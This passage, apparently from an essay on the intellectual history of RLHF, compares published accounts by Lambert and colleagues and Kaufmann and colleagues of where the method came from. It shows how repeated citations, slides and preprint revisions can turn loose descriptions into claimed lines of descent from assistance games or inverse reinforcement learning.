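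Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, begin their history of RLHF with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh the probability of a good or evil as well as its size. They then discuss Jeremy Bentham's attempt to put all pleasures and pains on one scale, and Frank Ramsey's 1931 work on measuring preferences and beliefs together. They trace a second line from the psychology of reward and Richard Bellman's work on optimal control to deep reinforcement learning. They want to show which assumptions RLHF has inherited, such as the assumption that a single number can represent what many people want.

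These are ancestors in a loose sense, and nobody supposes that the *Port-Royal Logic* led the 2017 team to build a reward model. In their timeline, Lambert and colleagues distinguish continuous developments of a technology from motivations and conceptual links, which is close to the difference between sources of method and sources of motive. They trace the use of RLHF on language models to a 2018 paper by Leike and others on reward modeling. That date seems too late for the motive, since Christiano was already thinking about language systems in 2015.

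Lambert and colleagues cite the 2016 paper on assistance games once, when discussing whether one can compare how much different people value things. They write that the assumption that one can has inspired work on value alignment, and give the paper as an example. They do not cite it as an ancestor of RLHF. The example is odd, because the 2016 game has only one human and so involves no comparison between people. Later versions with several humans would fit better.

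One of the three authors, Thomas Gilbert, was at the center, and Russell lists him among its recent doctoral graduates. He would have known the Berkeley work well and had some reason to give it a prominent place. He and his co-authors don't present it as a source of RLHF, which is modest evidence that people at the center didn't generally describe it as one.

Nathan Lambert has since written a book and a course on RLHF. The chapter on its history, Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF*, states at the start that it isn't comprehensive and focuses on recent work that led to ChatGPT. In *Lecture 1* of the 2026 course, Lambert lists only three works under "RLHF before language models": TAMER, the 2017 paper, and the first use of the method on language models in 2019. In *Lecture 8*, he says that preferences became the core of RLHF because "the alignment community" wanted to optimize for complicated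 objectives such as human values. He doesn't single out anyone in that community, which includes Christiano and Leike as well as the Berkeley center.

| Account | Ancestors | Assistance games | Approval-directed agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | TAMER and similar systems; Akrour and Cheng (2011) | Not among the origins | Not among the origins | Dates of publication, use of terms |
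| Lambert and colleagues | *Port-Royal Logic*, Bentham, Ramsey, Bellman, deep reinforcement learning | One citation, as work on value alignment | Not in the historical part | Publications in each field |
| Lambert, first lecture | TAMER | Not listed | Not listed | None, only a list |

None of these accounts is strong evidence about what influenced the 2017 team. They rely on publications, and use neither Christiano's 2015 blog posts nor the interviews in which he and Leike explained themselves. They all leave out approval-directed agents, which Christiano certainly knew about because he proposed them. Since they missed his own essay, they could easily have missed a conversation about assistance games too. The three-item list even leaves out Akrour, Wilson and Daniel.

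### How a description can turn into an ancestry

Lambert's claim about inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF changed as he repeated it. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that there is "little mention" of inverse reinforcement learning in the literature on RLHF, although the two are closely related. They attributed this to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. Lambert repeats the remark and the explanation almost word for word in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the book. In the 2026 course, he omits the explanation and calls inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent from RLHF practice".

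The slide turned a claim about what researchers write into a claim about what they do. The original claim was already doubtful for the 2017 paper, which cites Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning and places itself in a trend that includes guided cost learning, a deep version of that method. A student who has only the slide would conclude that the two fields were unrelated. The change need not have been careless, since slides are short and qualifications are easy to cut.

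In the book, Lambert also repeats the sentence that mentions the 2016 paper on assistance games, with the same questionable link to comparisons between people. The book is therefore not independent evidence for that link.

The critic's link to Shah is an example of a faster change. Shah had written a mixed review of Russell's book, and the critic turned it into evidence for what people "widely" believe. The correction came quickly because Filan checked the link and Shah was there to answer, which doesn't happen with most citations.

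The claim that RLHF descends from assistance games could arise from statements that are each defensible. Christiano and his co-authors say their work could be seen as an instance of the framework. Russell says other groups' settings can be understood within it, and Shah says a lot of early RLHF work was done at the center. Someone combining these statements from memory could easily write that RLHF grew out of the center's work on assistance games, which none of these people said.

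The 2017 paper's revision history makes this mistake easier. Readers who look up the paper today will probably find the current preprint and cite its paragraph on assistance games with the year 2017, without knowing that earlier versions lack it.
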